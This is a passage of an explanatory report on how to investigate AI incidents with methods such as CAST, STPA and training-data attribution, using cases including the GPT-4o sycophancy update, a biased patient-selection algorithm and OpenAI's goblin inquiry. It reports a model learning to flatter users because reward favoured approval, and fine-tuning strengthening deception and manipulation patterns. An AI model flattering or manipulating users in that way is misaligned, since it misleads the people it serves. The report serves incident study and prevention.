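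Entropic Thoughts applies CAST to the service freeze that a support team had blamed on two incompatible settings. One setting let the program do several tasks at once. The developer who built it had left it off as a precaution, and an operations engineer later turned it on because it made the customer's system 1.8 times as fast. The second setting supported a new business project. Each decision was reasonable given what the person knew, so the analysis moves on to whether developers and operations staff understood the risk differently, and why another part of the software accepted corrupted data.

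The evidence for CAST is encouraging but limited. Wong and Pawlicki report that healthcare studies found more causal factors with CAST than with conventional root-cause analysis, although finding more factors does not necessarily make an analysis more accurate. In *Implementing CAST and Designing the STAMP-Enhanced Learning And Reporting System*, Wong (2021) trained a hospital safety team to use an improved version of CAST. The team identified why both frontline staff and their managers made unsafe decisions, and learned more than with its conventional technique. But this was one team analysing one incident, using materials that Wong had designed in a thesis supervised by Leveson.

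CAST also takes time, and newcomers find its concepts unfamiliar and the control structure hard to draw. Wong and Pawlicki suggest limiting the scope when resources are short, and cite one useful analysis that covered only two levels of a hospital system. They also allow investigators who already understand a system well to skip drawing the control structure if they document the system's behaviour in another way.

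### An algorithm that chose patients by predicted cost

Matt Walsh and David Schulker of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute applied all five parts of CAST to the AI incident involving the patient-selection model that used healthcare costs as a stand-in for illness. *Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems* (Walsh and Schulker, 2025) starts with the events.

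Health systems offered extra care to patients with complex needs, but the programme was expensive and places were limited. Developers trained a model on past insurance claims to predict each patient's future costs, and hospitals used its predictions as risk scores. Patients above the 97th percentile entered the programme automatically, and those above the 55th were referred for evaluation. A later study found that Black patients in the programme were significantly sicker than white patients with the same score.

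Walsh and Schulker define the loss as death or injury, the hazard as the system's failure to enrol high-risk patients, and the safety constraint as the requirement that it enrol them. Past claims understated how ill Black patients were. A Black patient who was ill enough for automatic enrolment could therefore score below the 97th percentile and get only a referral, or below the 55th and get nothing.

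The control structure has four controllers. Hospital administrators approve or reject the algorithm, and machine-learning engineers train it on historic claims. The algorithm enrols some patients and refers others to doctors, who make their own enrolment decisions. The algorithm counts as a controller here because it determines what happens to patients.

| Controller | Contribution to the loss | Reasons |
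|---|---|---|
| Administrators | Approved a model that predicted an imperfect stand-in for need | The model was a black box to them; they had no feedback on how well it worked in use |
| Engineers | Chose insurance costs as the stand-in | Limited awareness of the medical and social context; no better measure available; no feedback from use |
| Algorithm | Did not enrol some patients with complex needs | It predicted future claims instead of future needs |
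| Doctors | Did not enrol some patients with complex needs | The algorithm made automatic assignments; doctors trusted it and showed a similar bias in their own choices |

Walsh and Schulker find that, in the structure as a whole, the algorithm had a great deal of authority while the people around it had little information about its decisions. Administrators and doctors did not know how it calculated the scores. They had medical and social knowledge that could have improved its design, but this knowledge did not reach the engineers.

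An obvious repair would be to let doctors make the final decision, with the algorithm offering a recommendation or a list of risk factors. Walsh and Schulker point out that this would work only if doctors did not share the algorithm's bias. Their improvement programme has four recommendations:

1. Include subject-matter experts and diverse panels in designing and reviewing the algorithm.
2. Train the model to predict a different measure of health, such as the number of active chronic conditions.
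3. Collect and publish the algorithm's decisions, with identifying details removed, so that doctors, administrators and patients can see how it treats different groups.
4. Explore other ways to divide the work between the algorithm and the doctors.

The second recommendation would change what the model learns, and the third would supply the missing feedback. An investigator who stopped at "biased algorithm" would probably have made the second recommendation but not the third, so the next model's errors could also have gone unnoticed.

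However, the second recommendation is hard to reconcile with one of the engineers' reasons. If no better measure was available, it is unclear how the engineers could have used the number of chronic conditions. They may have lacked the data, or they may have had it and never considered using it. These explanations call for different fixes, and an investigator would have to ask the engineers which is right. According to Kroll and colleagues, the developers were concerned about bias, so "limited awareness" may also be too simple an explanation.

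Walsh and Schulker took the case from the public AI Incident Database, so the reasons in their analysis are probably reconstructions. Leveson had the same difficulty with Moerdijk. The official report did not explain why the plant's automated control system gave operators so little help during a restart, and Leveson could only guess at some of the reasons for management's decisions. CAST depends on reasons more than the other methods do, so a lack of interviews weakens it more.

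The analysis also has a narrower boundary than an AcciMap would. It includes no regulator or insurer, and the improvement programme assigns nobody to carry out its recommendations.

### One hundred incidents

Walsh and Schulker also looked for patterns in 100 incidents from the same database, focusing on AI systems that had caused tangible harm or nearly done so. They identified 7 kinds of loss and 14 hazards.

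The most common losses were death or injury and damage to property. Mobile AI systems caused most of these, often by not keeping a minimum distance from something else. Medical decision systems also caused some. Loss of freedom and loss of income or benefits were also common. These came mainly from systems that supported social, judicial and workplace decisions, where the usual hazards were imposing a sanction or withholding a benefit.

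None of these losses or hazards is specific to AI, since a human driver can get too close to another car and a clerk can wrongly stop a payment. Walsh and Schulker suggest that the unsafe actions, the scenarios behind them and the solutions may be specific to AI. An investigator could borrow a list of losses and hazards from an older field, but would still have to work out why this system acted as it did.

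Public records are a poor source for that second task because news reports rarely include what an engineer believed when choosing a training target. The 100-incident study therefore mostly covers the first part of CAST.

Its counts also depend on which incidents people noticed and reported. A car crash is more likely to enter a database than a chatbot's gradual shift toward flattery. The focus on tangible harm probably excludes many incidents like the GPT-4o update, whose harm is hard to identify.

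### The training loop behind GPT-4o

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) points out that an AI system can be either a controller or a controlled process. The patient-selection algorithm was the controlled process during training, when engineers adjusted it until it predicted costs well, and became a controller when hospitals used it. The paper draws a separate control loop for each phase of an AI system's life but analyses only the operating phase in detail, while an investigator of the GPT-4o update needs to analyse the development phase.

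OpenAI has not published a CAST analysis of the update, so the one below is an illustration based on the company's 2 May account. The loss is harm to users' wellbeing. The hazard is that ChatGPT validates doubts and impulsive plans much more often than before, and the constraint is that it must not be sycophantic. Whether the hazard leads to a loss depends on conditions OpenAI doesn't control, such as whether a user in a mental-health crisis asks ChatGPT for advice that week.

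| Controller | Control actions | Feedback | Working assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training program | Adjusts the model's weights | Reward scores, including one based on users' ratings | A higher total score means a better answer (built into the reward formula) |
| Developers of the update | Choose data, reward signals and their weights; combine the changes | Tests of separate changes; offline evaluations | Changes that look beneficial separately will be beneficial together |
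| People approving the release | Launch a version, hold it back or restore an old one | Offline evaluations, A/B tests, testers' comments | Good test results outweigh a few testers' unease |

The actions and feedback mostly follow OpenAI's account. The working assumptions are inferences, except for OpenAI's stated expectation that the update would be fairly subtle. An investigator would ask what that expectation was based on and whether anyone had compared the combined model with its predecessor for changes in personality.

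Users' approval ratings are misleading feedback in this loop, even though they accurately record what users like. Suppose that a version's average rating is

y = h + kf

where h measures how helpful the version is, f measures how much it flatters, and k is the extra credit users give for flattery. If k is 0.5, a new version that is 1 point less helpful and 4 points more flattering will have a rating 1 point higher (−1 + 0.5 × 4 = 1). Anyone who judges the version by its rating will conclude that it has improved.

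Feedback from approval ratings can reinforce flattery, whereas a thermostat's feedback corrects error by turning the heating down when the room gets warm. Reinforcing loops are hard to show on an AcciMap. Leveson defines risk by how well the controls can enforce the safety constraints. By this definition, if OpenAI was right that the update weakened the reward signal that had limited sycophancy, the risk rose during training, before any user saw the model and without any part failing.

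A control diagram also shows that the ratings went to both the training program and the people approving the release, a connection that the fishbone diagram split across separate bones. Moerdijk had a similar weakness, because the automated control system and the operators depended on the same incomplete temperature readings.

An investigator who draws the loop this way does not need to find a broken part. They can explain the launch as the result of reasonable decisions made with poor information, then look for feedback that was missing (a measurement of sycophancy) or easy to override (the testers' unease).

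A sycophancy score would improve the feedback but would not be enough to show that the system was safe. Kroll and colleagues classify benchmark results, including those for safety and alignment, as properties of a component. Safety also depends on who uses the model and how, so developers need feedback from real use too, preferably based on something other than users' approval.

### Where the control view runs out

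CAST works best when investigators can find out what each controller took to be true (its process model). They can interview an operator and compare the answers with the instrument readings, and they can often inspect the stored values in ordinary software. A language model in use is also a controller of sorts, since it chooses its answers using what it has picked up about the user and the situation. But nobody can read its process model directly from its billions of weights, and its own explanations are weak evidence of what that process model contains.

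Barrett and colleagues are more optimistic about applying control theory to AI. They note that people are also somewhat inscrutable, yet engineers have long included them in control structures. This is a fair argument for drawing the model as a box in the diagram, but it doesn't help an investigator fill in the box. An entry such as "GPT-4o believed that users wanted praise" would be a guess, and the investigator should label it as one or leave the space blank.

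CAST also can't identify which reward or data produced a behaviour. The ratings and the fresher data both fed into GPT-4o's training, so both belong on the diagram, however much or little each contributed to the flattery. The diagram shows how an influence could have reached the model, but the investigator needs experiments to measure how much each one mattered.

The patient-selection case was easier to explain because the engineers had chosen a single target for the model to predict. Once the investigators knew this target was cost, they had a specific explanation for the biased scores. GPT-4o had several reward signals and several simultaneous changes, so many explanations remain possible even when the structure of its training is known.

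### Reusing a hazard analysis after an incident

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) applies the same theory before an accident. Analysts identify the losses and hazards, model the control structure, look for unsafe control actions, and work out scenarios that could lead to them. A control action can be unsafe in four ways: the controller fails to take it when it is needed, takes it when it causes a hazard, takes it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. For the GPT-4o update, launching a sycophantic version is an example of the second type, and a late rollback would be an example of the third.

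*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) proposes that AI companies carry out STPA on their most advanced systems and reuse the results if something goes wrong. CAST needs the same kind of control structure, so investigators could start from an existing diagram and list of unsafe actions instead of creating them in the days after an incident. The preparation need not take much staff time. Mylius reports that two engineers in a pilot at Google, working part-time for five months, found defects, and that finding these earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

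It is useful to compare the incident with the earlier STPA, which should in theory already contain the scenario that occurred. Henderson lists three possible explanations for why the scenario was missing from the analysis or happened anyway. The analysts may have missed it, they may have identified it but nobody put an effective control in place, or the system or its surroundings may have changed since the analysis.

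There is no sign that OpenAI had carried out an STPA on GPT-4o, but the public record fits the second explanation best, because the company knew of the risk of sycophancy and had no release test for it. The third may also apply, because more people had come to use ChatGPT for personal advice.

Investigators may have no earlier hazard analysis to reuse. Mylius found that some AI companies' safety frameworks mentioned workshops and discussions with experts, but that none described a systematic method for identifying hazards.

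The second obstacle is scope. Mylius's demonstration covers a deployed system, and the detailed analysis by Barrett and colleagues also starts after development. Mylius argues that STPA is useful for analysing the system around a model, and treats the processes inside the model as a separate research problem. That division is sensible, but training is also part of the surrounding system, since people choose the rewards and data. Someone investigating the GPT-4o update with a diagram of deployment alone would find no reward signals on it. Mylius cites work by Ayvali that applies STPA to the wider development process, and a company should include development in its analysis if it wants that analysis to be useful after an incident of learned behaviour.

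Investigators should also check a diagram from an earlier analysis against current records, because it shows how the system worked, or how people thought it worked, at the time. At Moerdijk, an analysis based on the original catalyst tests would have ruled out the reaction that destroyed the reactor.

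## How the methods compare and which to use

Researchers have compared accident-analysis methods by applying several to the same accident, or by giving several analysts the same task. Both the method and the investigator affect which causes are reported. These studies concern physical accidents, including a car crash, a derailment and a ferry disaster, so only some of their results apply to a model's learned behaviour.

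### One crash, eight methods

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

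The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system while distracted by a phone. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its operators and too little protection against their complacency, and traced all of these to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited the pedestrian's drug use and decision to cross outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated-vehicle testing. The driving system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified them correctly. Its design made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

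Stanton, Salmon and colleagues, in *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, applied eight methods to the crash before the final report was available. They worked from a short preliminary NTSB report and news coverage. The table shows how the causes differ across five of their analyses.

| Method | Causes it brought in | Highest level it reached |
|---|---|---|
| STEP, a timeline of each participant's actions | Operator looking down; driving system slow to classify the pedestrian; emergency braking disabled; dark road | People and equipment at the scene |
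| Fault tree, which joins causes with AND and OR gates | Eight-hour shifts alone in the car; complacency; no warning to the operator; a paved area that looked like a crossing | Working conditions |
| HFACS, a fixed list of human and organisational failings | Too many tasks for one operator; Uber's failure to identify risky behaviour in its test programme | Company |
| AcciMap | No national or international standards for designing and testing the automation | International bodies |
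| CAST | Volvo let Uber disable the braking; Uber's training did not guard against phone use | International bodies |

All eight analyses include the disabled emergency braking. Uber's engineers had turned it off because they expected it to react to false obstacles and make the ride erratic. Several of the analyses also mention that the driving system had already classified the pedestrian as an unknown object, then as a car, then as a bicycle, but none explains these errors. An investigator could easily stop at the disabled braking because it was a configuration choice, which a company can reverse.

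The NTSB's finding about crosswalks is part of the explanation. It relied on information about how Uber had designed the system, which no diagram could have provided. In an AI incident investigation, access to that kind of information will often matter more than the choice of method.

Stanton and colleagues recommend AcciMap for road crashes. Their map has 39 decisions, actions and events, and led to 21 possible recommendations. However, their comparison of the methods is somewhat biased towards AcciMap. The team rated the methods partly by its own judgement, and one set of criteria was seven principles from Rasmussen, who devised AcciMap. AcciMap met six of the principles, missing only the one on drift towards unsafe performance, and most of the other methods met five.

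### What the extra time buys

On 23 February 2007 a train derailed near Grayrigg in northern England, killing one passenger. The cause was a faulty set of points, the movable rails that direct a train from one track to another. The bars holding these rails in position had failed one after another. An inspection due five days earlier should have revealed the damage, but a manager had forgotten it.

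*Systems thinking, the Swiss Cheese Model and accident analysis* (Underwood and Waterson, 2013) compares three methods by applying them to the same official report on this accident. Underwood used CAST and the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) model, which is used to find holes in successive layers of defence. Waterson used AcciMap. They then reviewed each other's work and settled disagreements by discussion, so the study does not measure how well independent analysts would have agreed.

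CAST took about twice as long as either of the other methods, but it recorded what each part of the railway was responsible for, what information that part had and why it acted as it did. The AcciMap and the ATSB chart each fitted the whole accident into one diagram but left out how missing feedback had affected managers' decisions. The CAST results were spread over several documents and would be harder to explain to outsiders.

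CAST took longer than AcciMap partly because it covers more. Underwood and Waterson thought that AcciMap would have taken about as long if they had added two companion diagrams, one showing who makes decisions and the other who communicates with whom. They suggest that the ATSB model suits practitioners, who are under pressure to finish, and that CAST may suit researchers better.

Both of the more demanding methods needed evidence that was not available. Waterson left the national government level of the AcciMap empty because the official report had no information about it. Underwood could not tell whether years of reorganisation at Network Rail, which ran the tracks, had raised the risk. During a live investigation, such gaps would show which records to request next.

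### How far analysts agree

A method is reliable if different analysts get similar results with it, or if one analyst gets similar results twice. It is valid if its results are right. Reliability is much easier to measure, since measuring it doesn't require knowing the true causes.

*Four studies, two methods, one accident* (Filho, Jun and Waterson, 2018) compared four existing analyses of the Sewol, a South Korean ferry that capsized in 2014. The two analyses that used STAMP, the accident model behind CAST, shared 65% of their causal factors, and the two that used AcciMap shared 38%. The overlap between a STAMP analysis and an AcciMap analysis was as low as 8%, so a company that commissioned one of each could receive two lists with few causes in common.

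Each of the first two percentages comes from a single pair of analyses, so the gap between them could be due more to the analysts than to the methods. Counting shared causes also takes judgement. An earlier version of the comparison, *Four studies, two methods and one accident* (2017), put the overlaps at 61% and 31%. It also found that the recommendations in each study reflected what the analyst knew and focused on.

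Overlap between the methods' findings is a questionable measure of validity, though Filho and colleagues use it as one. Two methods can produce the same wrong finding. Their findings can also differ because they describe the same problem differently. For example, an AcciMap may have a box for a decision where a CAST analysis lists the feedback the decision-maker lacked.

*Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023) describes a more controlled experiment. Thirty safety practitioners and researchers learned AcciMap, CAST and a newer method called AcciNet, spent an hour applying each to the Uber crash, and repeated the analyses four weeks later. Participants received the contributing factors, so they only had to classify them and, in AcciMap, draw the links between them.

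Even with this help, agreement was only weak to moderate. Different analysts agreed with each other significantly more when they used CAST than when they used the other two methods, but they were no more consistent with their own earlier work. Some of CAST's advantage may come from an easier task, since participants had 17 factors to classify in CAST and 37 in AcciMap, and the researchers had already filled in part of the CAST form. The comparison between analysts also used only ten of the 30 participants.

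The same paper summarises a study by Igene, Johnson and Long in which three healthcare teams drew AcciMaps of one incident. The teams drew 15, 31 and 21 causal links. They agreed more about physical events and people's actions than about organisational causes. Analysts would probably also agree less about the inferred boxes for competition and management priorities on the GPT-4o map.

*Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2021) measured validity by comparing practitioners' results with an analysis by experts. AcciMap, CAST and AcciNet all had moderate scores, which the researchers judged unsatisfactory. The expert analysis is a reasonable standard for a fully investigated crash, but experts can also be wrong.

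### What carries over to learned behaviour

Analysts will almost certainly disagree about AI incidents too. Sidhu and colleagues note that the AI Incident Database offers several classification schemes because reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. CAST would probably take a similar amount of work for AI incidents, although an investigator would have to learn how a company trains its models before drawing the control structure.

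The agreement figures are less useful. At Grayrigg, investigators could examine broken bars and missing bolts, and everyone who later analysed the accident started from their findings. If two analysts of the GPT-4o update both read OpenAI's account of 2 May, they will both list the reward based on users' ratings as a cause. Their agreement would not be further evidence that the reward caused the flattery, because both took it from the same document.

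None of these comparisons checks a method's findings against a training cause known in advance. They also leave out the five whys and the fishbone diagram, so they can't rank all four methods in this report. The 2019 review *What do applications of system thinking analysis methods tell us* predicts that advanced automation and artificial general intelligence will expose further flaws in accident-analysis methods.

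### A test with a planted cause

Researchers could test the methods on learned behaviour by creating incidents whose causes they know. They would train several versions of a small chatbot, with a deliberate change in each. One version might get a larger reward for users' approval. Another might get three changes that make it sycophantic only in combination. A third would differ only in its system prompt, to catch analysts who attribute every incident to training. Before using a version, the researchers would have to confirm that the planted change caused the behaviour.

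The planted cause should resemble a real diffuse influence, such as honest ratings given too much weight. A batch of corrupted data would be a component fault, and finding it would show little about how a method handles diffuse influences.

Analysts who don't know the answer would then receive the kind of evidence a company has after an incident, such as a list of 20 changes, samples of the data, test results and statements from staff. The researchers would randomly assign each analyst to use the five whys, a fishbone diagram, AcciMap, CAST or no formal method, and would give everyone the same number of hours. The group with no formal method matters because experienced engineers might do just as well by talking the problem through.

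The scoring has to penalise wrong answers, or the best strategy would be to list everything. Hulme and colleagues used signal detection theory, which counts false alarms and correct rejections as well as hits and misses. One common score of this type is a correlation:

r = (H × C − F × M) / √[(H + F)(H + M)(C + F)(C + M)]

H is the number of real causes the analyst names (hits), M is the number missed, F is the number of false alarms, and C is the number of harmless changes correctly left out. A perfect analysis scores 1, and guessing scores about 0.

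Suppose four of the 20 changes are real causes. One analyst names five changes, three of them correctly, so H = 3, M = 1, F = 2 and C = 14, and the score is 0.58. Another names 15 changes, including all four causes, so H = 4, M = 0, F = 11 and C = 5. The second analyst missed no causes but scores only 0.29 because 11 of the 15 named changes were not causes, and a company that acted on the list would waste most of its effort.

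The researchers should also record where each analyst stopped. In a version where the system prompt and training both caused the incident, an analyst who stops at the prompt has found a real cause but missed the one in training, which will produce the next incident. Each analyst would also need to analyze several incidents, since one success could be luck.

### Language models as analysts

A language model can read far more logs than a person and can turn an incident report into a fault tree or a draft AcciMap within minutes. An investigator can also easily test one kind of reliability by asking the model for 20 drafts from the same evidence and counting how often each cause appears. A cause that appears in only two drafts is suspect, but even one that appears in all 20 may be wrong, because the model can repeat the same mistake.

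The drafts can't contain more reliable evidence than the reports behind them. Public reports of AI incidents seldom explain how the system worked, so a model that builds a fault tree from one must guess the technical causes or leave them out. The finished tree may look equally reliable either way. An investigator can reduce this risk by requiring the model to quote the passage that supports each cause and marking every cause without one as a guess.

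Famous accidents are also poor tests of a model's accuracy. A model trained on text about the Uber crash or the GPT-4o update can repeat the published explanation without analysing anything. Researchers could avoid this problem by using incidents with planted causes and keeping the answers private. They could then score a model in the same way as the human analysts. Until an investigator has such a score for the model in use, its drafts are best treated as possible causes to add to the fishbone diagram.

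### Choosing a method

IEC 62740, the international standard on root-cause analysis, divides an investigation into five stages: initiation, establishing the facts, analysis, validation and presenting the results. The four methods in the table are mainly for the analysis stage. If investigators suspect that a model's training caused the incident, they need an experiment to validate this, whichever method they used.

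None of the studies above timed all four methods, so the times in the table are rough estimates for a small team that has already collected its evidence.

| Method | Input | Time | Typical output | What it misses on training causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five whys | People who know the event; a record or test for each link | Hours | One chain of causes and one repair | Causes that act together, and any the participants don't know about |
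| Fishbone diagram | A list of changes; staff from training, testing and deployment | Hours | Candidate causes to test | How causes combine, and which of them are real |
| AcciMap | Documents from the developer, the deployer and any regulator | Days | One map of causes across organisations | Whether a reward or dataset really changed the behaviour |
| CAST | Interviews; records of decisions and feedback | Days to weeks | Reasons for each decision; missing controls and feedback | Which reward or dataset produced the behaviour |

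Koessler and Schuett advise AI companies to use several techniques when assessing risks, instead of relying on one. The same advice suits investigations, because the methods in the table produce different things. An investigator can choose among them as follows:

1. Start with the result of the first sorting. If reversing one setting or repairing one bug restores the old failure rate, and the harm was minor, use the five whys.
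2. If the cause is learned behaviour or a mixture, draw a fishbone diagram of everything that changed, and use it to plan experiments.
3. If the training records are unavailable, ask the developer for the specific records that the diagram calls for. Until they arrive, label every training cause "potential".
4. If the incident caused serious harm, or could have, add CAST, even when the technical cause looks simple. Use AcciMap instead if nobody will give interviews, or if the main decisions were spread across several companies and a regulator.
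5. For a serious incident, have two people analyse the same evidence separately before they compare results. Where they disagree, look for more evidence before settling the matter by discussion.

The fourth step also applies to simple faults because the severity of an incident depends on more than its technical cause. Uber's disabled braking would have been easy to reverse, but a five-whys chain that ended there could have left out the operators' working conditions and the company's poor risk assessment.

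Legal deadlines may require a company to report an incident before it has finished its analysis. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the EU's AI Act allows 2 to 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on the harm. California allows 15 days for a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A company can classify the failure and draw a fishbone diagram in that time, but it can rarely complete a CAST analysis and retraining experiments. The first report should therefore list the causes that are still untested.

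For the GPT-4o update, the right method depends on who is investigating. OpenAI had the training records and could interview everyone involved, so it could have used a fishbone diagram to plan its experiments and CAST to examine the launch decision. An outside investigator with only the company's posts and newspaper interviews could draw the fishbone diagram and a partial AcciMap, but would need to interview the people involved before completing a full CAST analysis.

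## Testing a suspected training cause

When any of the four methods suggests a cause in training, an investigator has to test it by measuring the model, its training data or retrained copies of the model. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is a detailed public account of such an inquiry. The fault it describes was mostly harmless, and its instances were unusually easy to count.

### The goblin inquiry

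Starting with GPT-5.1, launched in November 2025, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. Users had complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%.

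These counts rule out the explanation that employees had just started noticing a word that had always been there. They don't show whether the increase came from the model or from something else that changed at the same time, such as the settings or the questions people asked. OpenAI did not find the level especially alarming, but goblins became a concern again a few months later.

With GPT-5.4, mentions rose further, and OpenAI looked at where they occurred. Users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, and the one called "Nerdy" produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". The rate per response was therefore about 78 times the rate elsewhere:

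(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

OpenAI reasoned that a general internet trend would have spread more evenly. But two causes other than training could still explain the clustering. The system prompt for Nerdy told the model to be playful and to enjoy the world's strangeness, which might have been enough to make it mention goblins. People who choose a nerdy assistant may also ask more questions about fantasy games. Running the same questions with and without the prompt would separate these two effects.

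OpenAI then examined outputs that the model had written during reinforcement learning. With help from Codex, its coding agent, it compared those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with others written for the same task. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score outputs containing either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

The outputs answered the same task, so a difference in subject can't explain the scores. But the creature outputs may have been more playful in other ways, and the reward may have favoured that playfulness. An investigator could check by replacing "goblin" with a duller word and scoring the otherwise unchanged output again. Training would have encouraged goblins whether the reward favoured the word or the playfulness, but if it favoured playfulness, a penalty on the word "goblin" wouldn't stop the model from picking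 up another tic.

The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so it did not directly explain the goblins in other conversations. OpenAI tracked goblin mentions during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt, so the prompt can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training to the model's general behaviour. This is probably right, but some other part of training could have raised both rates. A training run without the Nerdy reward would test this directly, but OpenAI does not report one.

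OpenAI also described a feedback loop. The reward makes the model mention goblins more often, developers reuse some of those answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and the fine-tuning makes the model mention goblins even more. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin", and others containing "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon". Most uses of "frog" were legitimate. The search confirmed that the words were in the data, but it didn't measure how much they contributed to the habit.

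In mid-March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, and GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned the creatures less often. GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause, never launched with that personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did. The recurrence is strong evidence that the Nerdy prompt had only made an existing tendency more visible. Anyone who had closed the inquiry in March would have wrongly concluded from the drop that the problem was fixed.

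OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress mentions of goblins in GPT-5.5. For future training, it removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the data. Because it changed the reward and the data together, a later fall in mentions won't show which change mattered more.

An investigation of the GPT-4o update could follow the same steps, but sycophancy has no telltale word to search for, so the investigator would first need a scored test for it.

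### Comparing checkpoints

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. Running the same test on each checkpoint shows when a behaviour appeared. If the developer kept the checkpoints, this needs no new training, so it usually takes the least compute of the three methods described here.

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) used checkpoints to investigate sycophancy in OLMo 3, a model whose developers publish its training data. They chose 1,000 factual questions that the model answered correctly, challenged each answer in 11 ways, and counted how often the model switched to a wrong answer. It switched 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after the next stage, direct preference optimisation (DPO). The rate stayed about the same through the final stage, reinforcement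 learning.

DPO trains a model on pairs of responses, making the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. The checkpoints showed that sycophancy increased at this stage, but not whether the method or the data caused the increase. In a second model, Tülu 3, sycophancy fell slightly during DPO. When Blank and colleagues repeated that stage with response pairs made by one of OLMo 3's recipes, sycophancy more than doubled. DPO's effect on sycophancy therefore depended on the data.

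A training stage can also amplify something the model learned earlier. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) compared four models before and after fine-tuning on harmful examples. The fine-tuning had strengthened internal activity patterns related to deception, manipulation and sarcasm. The researchers searched a million web documents from a pretraining collection for text linked to these patterns and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Comparing checkpoints would place the change at fine-tuning, although pretraining had probably supplied part of what fine-tuning strengthened.

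### Tracing behaviour to training examples

Training-data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a behaviour, without retraining the model. Many methods are based on influence functions. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, give the influence of a training example z on a behaviour φ in a form equivalent to

I(z, φ) = −∇φ(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here θ is the trained model's weights, and φ is a number that measures the behaviour, such as how likely the model is to give a set of flattering answers. ∇φ lists how much that number would change for a slight increase in each weight. L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts example z, and ∇L is the same kind of list for the loss. H, called the Hessian, describes how sharply the loss on the training data curves as the weights change. Its inverse, H⁻¹, reduces the estimated effect where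 the rest of the data strongly constrains the weights. The ᵀ means that the lists are multiplied together to give a single number.

Suppose the model has only one weight, and increasing it by one unit would raise the flattery measure by 2 and lower the loss on example z by 3. If H is 6, the influence is −2 × (1/6) × (−3) = 1. The result is positive, so giving z more importance in training would increase flattery. If the rest of the data constrained the weight twice as strongly, H would be 12 and the influence would be 0.5.

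Real models have billions of weights, so researchers have to approximate H or leave it out. TracIn, which *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) applies to reinforcement learning, leaves it out. At each of several checkpoints, TracIn measures how closely ∇L for the training example matches ∇L for a test example, then multiplies that measure by the learning rate (the size of the training steps). It then adds up the results.

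Ordinary influence functions often return training examples that merely share words or topics with the test answer. Kowal and colleagues give the example of an answer that advised violent revenge and also mentioned identity checks and privacy. Influence functions linked it to legal terms, tax relief and cooking. Their method, Concept Influence, replaces the test answer in the formula with a direction in the model's internal activity that represents a concept such as "evil". It linked the same answer to conspiracy theories and criminality.

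Two faster variants don't use the gradients (the ∇ terms). Projection difference measures how much more strongly the training answer activates the concept than the model's own answer to the same prompt. Vector filter measures only how strongly the training answer activates the concept. In a test on 1,000 examples, vector filter took 57 seconds, projection difference 142, and the two full methods nearly 1,200 each, not counting the time to calculate H⁻¹. At those speeds, a million examples would take about 16 hours, 39 hours and 13 days, respectively.

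Kowal and colleagues checked the rankings by removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining, which substantially reduced the unwanted trait. But half the examples in their datasets were bad by design, and there are far fewer clearly bad examples to find when the influence is spread thinly across the data. In OLMo 3's preference data, Blank and colleagues found only 11 examples in which a user corrected a fact, and none of them showed sycophantic agreement. Removing up to 60,000 examples selected by an attribution method that worked well on other behaviours had little effect on sycophancy.

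Attribution is also unreliable for reinforcement learning, where OpenAI suspected the causes of both the goblins and the GPT-4o flattery lay. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) planted a known cause by rewarding a small model for answering the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". Several attribution methods seemed to find the responsible training steps, scoring more than four times better than chance. But ranking the steps by gradient size alone, ignoring the behaviour, did as well or better in two of three training runs. The methods had mostly found the steps where the model was learning anything at all. When Nautiyal tried to identify individual responses, a fresh sample from the same model could reverse the result.

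*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing data or changing its importance. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports the claim they want to make. An investigator should therefore choose the method before seeing any results and report the results of every method tried.

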